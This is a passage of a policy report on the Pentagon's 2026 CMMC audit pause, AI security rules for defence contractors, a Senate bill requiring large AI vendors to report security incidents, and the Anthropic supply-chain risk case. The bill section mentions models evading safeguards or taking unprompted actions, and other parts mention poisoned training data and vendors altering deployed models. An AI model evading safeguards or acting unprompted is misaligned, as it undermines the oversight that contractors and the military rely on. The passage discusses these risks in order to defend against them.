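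More than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, arrived by the August deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes Davies as saying that more than half favoured the pause and "some level of reform". This is modest support, given that most respondents had something at stake. The figure also combines firms that wanted simpler paperwork with firms that wanted no audits. Some responses came from groups with many members, so the number of responses does not measure how many companies held each view.

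Davies argued that compliance "doesn't equal security", because an audit shows a contractor's condition only on the day of the visit. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and the drone company could make its network vulnerable the day after an audit. Davies wanted continuous checks instead. She also criticised CMMC for not covering the computers that run production lines. That criticism is fair if the aim is to keep factories working or prevent sabotage, but it is less relevant to keeping designs secret.

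In August, Katie Arrington took the opposite side in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), writing that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. She led the creation of CMMC and later served as the Pentagon's chief information officer, so she could be expected to defend it. Still, her point about timing has become stronger, because Britain's cyber agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

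The inspector general's 2019 audit suggests that, for a careless firm, suspending outside audits has much the same effect as dropping the security standard, though the Pentagon could reply that it left the standard unchanged.

The auditors made a similar case. In its response, the Cyber AB called self-assessment a failure and described CMMC's private, market-based audits as the "converse of bureaucracy", though it supported cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. The assessors' main worry was how anyone would prove that contractors were following federal policy. Davies acknowledged this worry and said the department still had to resolve it. The assessors would lose income without audits, but they have also seen more contractors' networks than almost anyone else. Even a trade group for contractors, the Professional Services Council, opposed weakening the requirements,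 according to Secureframe (2026), which sells compliance software.

*Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026), by the assessment firm Redspin, proposed a compromise that would keep independent checks for the riskiest contracts. This would also deal with the shortage of auditors. If the Pentagon required audits from only 5% of the 76,598 firms (an invented share), about 100 audit firms would each have to do about 13 audits a year instead of 255. Choosing which firms to audit would be difficult, because files that look harmless on their own can be valuable in combination.

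### The task force and its October proposals

The task force included officials from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence, legal and public affairs offices, and from the SBA and the White House. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), Davies would not name the task force's members or say how many there were, but she promised to publish its report.

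The 60 days ended on 11 September. Two days earlier, officials were still reading the responses, and Davies stressed that people, not AI, were doing the reading. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

One of those problems is the marking of CUI. In September Davies's office wrote that inconsistent marking by the government had caused "operational friction", and that stakeholders wanted disciplined marking by programme offices and standard guidance on common types of data. Better marking would cost contractors nothing and might save them money, since a firm that knows which files are CUI can keep them on a few well-protected computers instead of securing its whole network. For AI developers, standard guidance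 could also settle whether weights trained on military images count as CUI.

### What the pause means for the AI rules

Section 1513 does not require outside audits. The Pentagon could probably satisfy the statute by writing the AI rules into DFARS and letting contractors assess themselves, as they did from 2015 to 2025. But AI security is harder to assess than the earlier requirements. A firm can easily tell whether it requires a second proof of identity at login, but it may not know whether someone has poisoned its training data.

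The suspension is most damaging at Level 3, the highest level of CMMC. Congress wanted the most sensitive AI to have protection close to that of national security systems, and Level 3 was the nearest CMMC equivalent. The AI framework must now extend a programme whose highest level is on hold and whose future form is unknown. Waiting for the reform would delay the AI rules, while writing a separate scheme would give contractors another set of paperwork.

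The Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected contractors. Because only a few companies hold the most capable AI models that it buys, a small government team could plausibly examine all of those companies every year, though not every small firm that puts a vision model on a drone.

For those firms, the reform and the AI framework may both lead to continuous monitoring. Davies wants continuous checks, and Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to evaluate commercial products that monitor AI systems continuously. An automated monitor could detect a new memory stick or an unpatched router within hours, whereas a triennial audit might miss both. It could still miss the theft of the drone's small model, and someone would have to read its alarms at night. A company that monitored thousands of contractors would also hold a record of their weaknesses, which would make it a prime target.

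### The Senate bill on large AI suppliers

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a different approach for the largest AI companies. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require these companies to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, but would keep the accompanying security guidance voluntary. It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

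Under the bill, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. A covered company would have to disclose:

- its security measures, and who has access to its model weights and training;
- any unauthorised access to its data or models, or theft or sabotage of them;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions of its own.

The company would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. It would have to report a theft of weights or a similar national security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days.

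Requiring a company to list everyone who can access the weights is useful because the company has to count them. When Linwei Ding copied Google's files, thousands of employees could open the same material. Certifying the list four times a year would also keep it more current than a yearly affirmation like CMMC's would. But the bill, as Vincent describes it, would not require a company to shorten the list.

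The bill would hardly affect small weapon developers. Its $100 million threshold is more than fourteen times the drone company's annual revenue. It fits the companies that sell large general-purpose models. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed with eight technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

In October the bill was still a proposal. Congress often includes such bills in the annual defence act, and the act for 2027 was still pending when Byte Back mentioned it in July. Even if the bill passed, the 180 days it allows for writing rules would delay the first reports until well into 2027.

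### Anthropic and the vendor as a risk

The Pentagon left Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, out of its May agreements. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. In effect, this is a worry that the developer, rather than an outside hacker, might tamper with them. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and two courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes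 to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about influence. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

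If the military uses a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it at any time. If the military holds a fixed copy on a closed network, the vendor can change it only by supplying an update that the military chooses to install. The vendor's training still shapes how that copy responds, and no known test can rule out every unwanted behaviour.

The same is true of any company that trains a model for a weapon, even one that has never asked for restrictions. An army worried about this could test each new version before installing it and require its own signature on it as well as the company's. Both precautions would also help if an outsider stole the company's keys, whereas excluding one vendor does not protect the other vendors' models.
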